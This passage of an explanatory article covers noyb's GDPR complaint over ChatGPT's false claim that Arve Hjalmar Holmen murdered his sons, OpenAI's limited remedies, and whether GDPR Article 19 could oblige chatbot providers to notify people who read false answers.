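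Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third, and received a 21-year prison sentence (Fortune, 2025). The campaign group noyb (2025) filed a complaint against OpenAI on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority. noyb wants the authority to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model so that it no longer produces inaccurate results.

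noyb listed the complaint as pending 1 year and 8 months after filing it on 20 March 2025. The Irish Data Protection Commission now leads the case, and the last update on noyb's list dates from June 2025.

ChatGPT had already stopped repeating the story by the time of the complaint. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, noyb attributes this to the chatbot's ability to search the web. If that is right, the model could still produce the false story when it doesn't search. In an earlier complaint, from April 2024, noyb asked OpenAI to correct or erase a public figure's wrong date of birth. noyb's *AI hallucinations* reports that OpenAI said it couldn't correct the data, and heise online adds that the company offered only to block certain prompts. Blocking a prompt stops some people from seeing the error but doesn't correct it, and it can hide accurate information about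 the person.

Holmen fears that someone could read the story and believe it. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation that corrects or erases personal data to tell everyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This could require a chatbot provider to notify users who had read a false answer about a person. The provider could reply that finding those users would take disproportionate effort, or that searching their conversations would invade their privacy. The GDPR covers only personal data, so it gives the woman with the antibiotics no right to a correction about what cures a cold.
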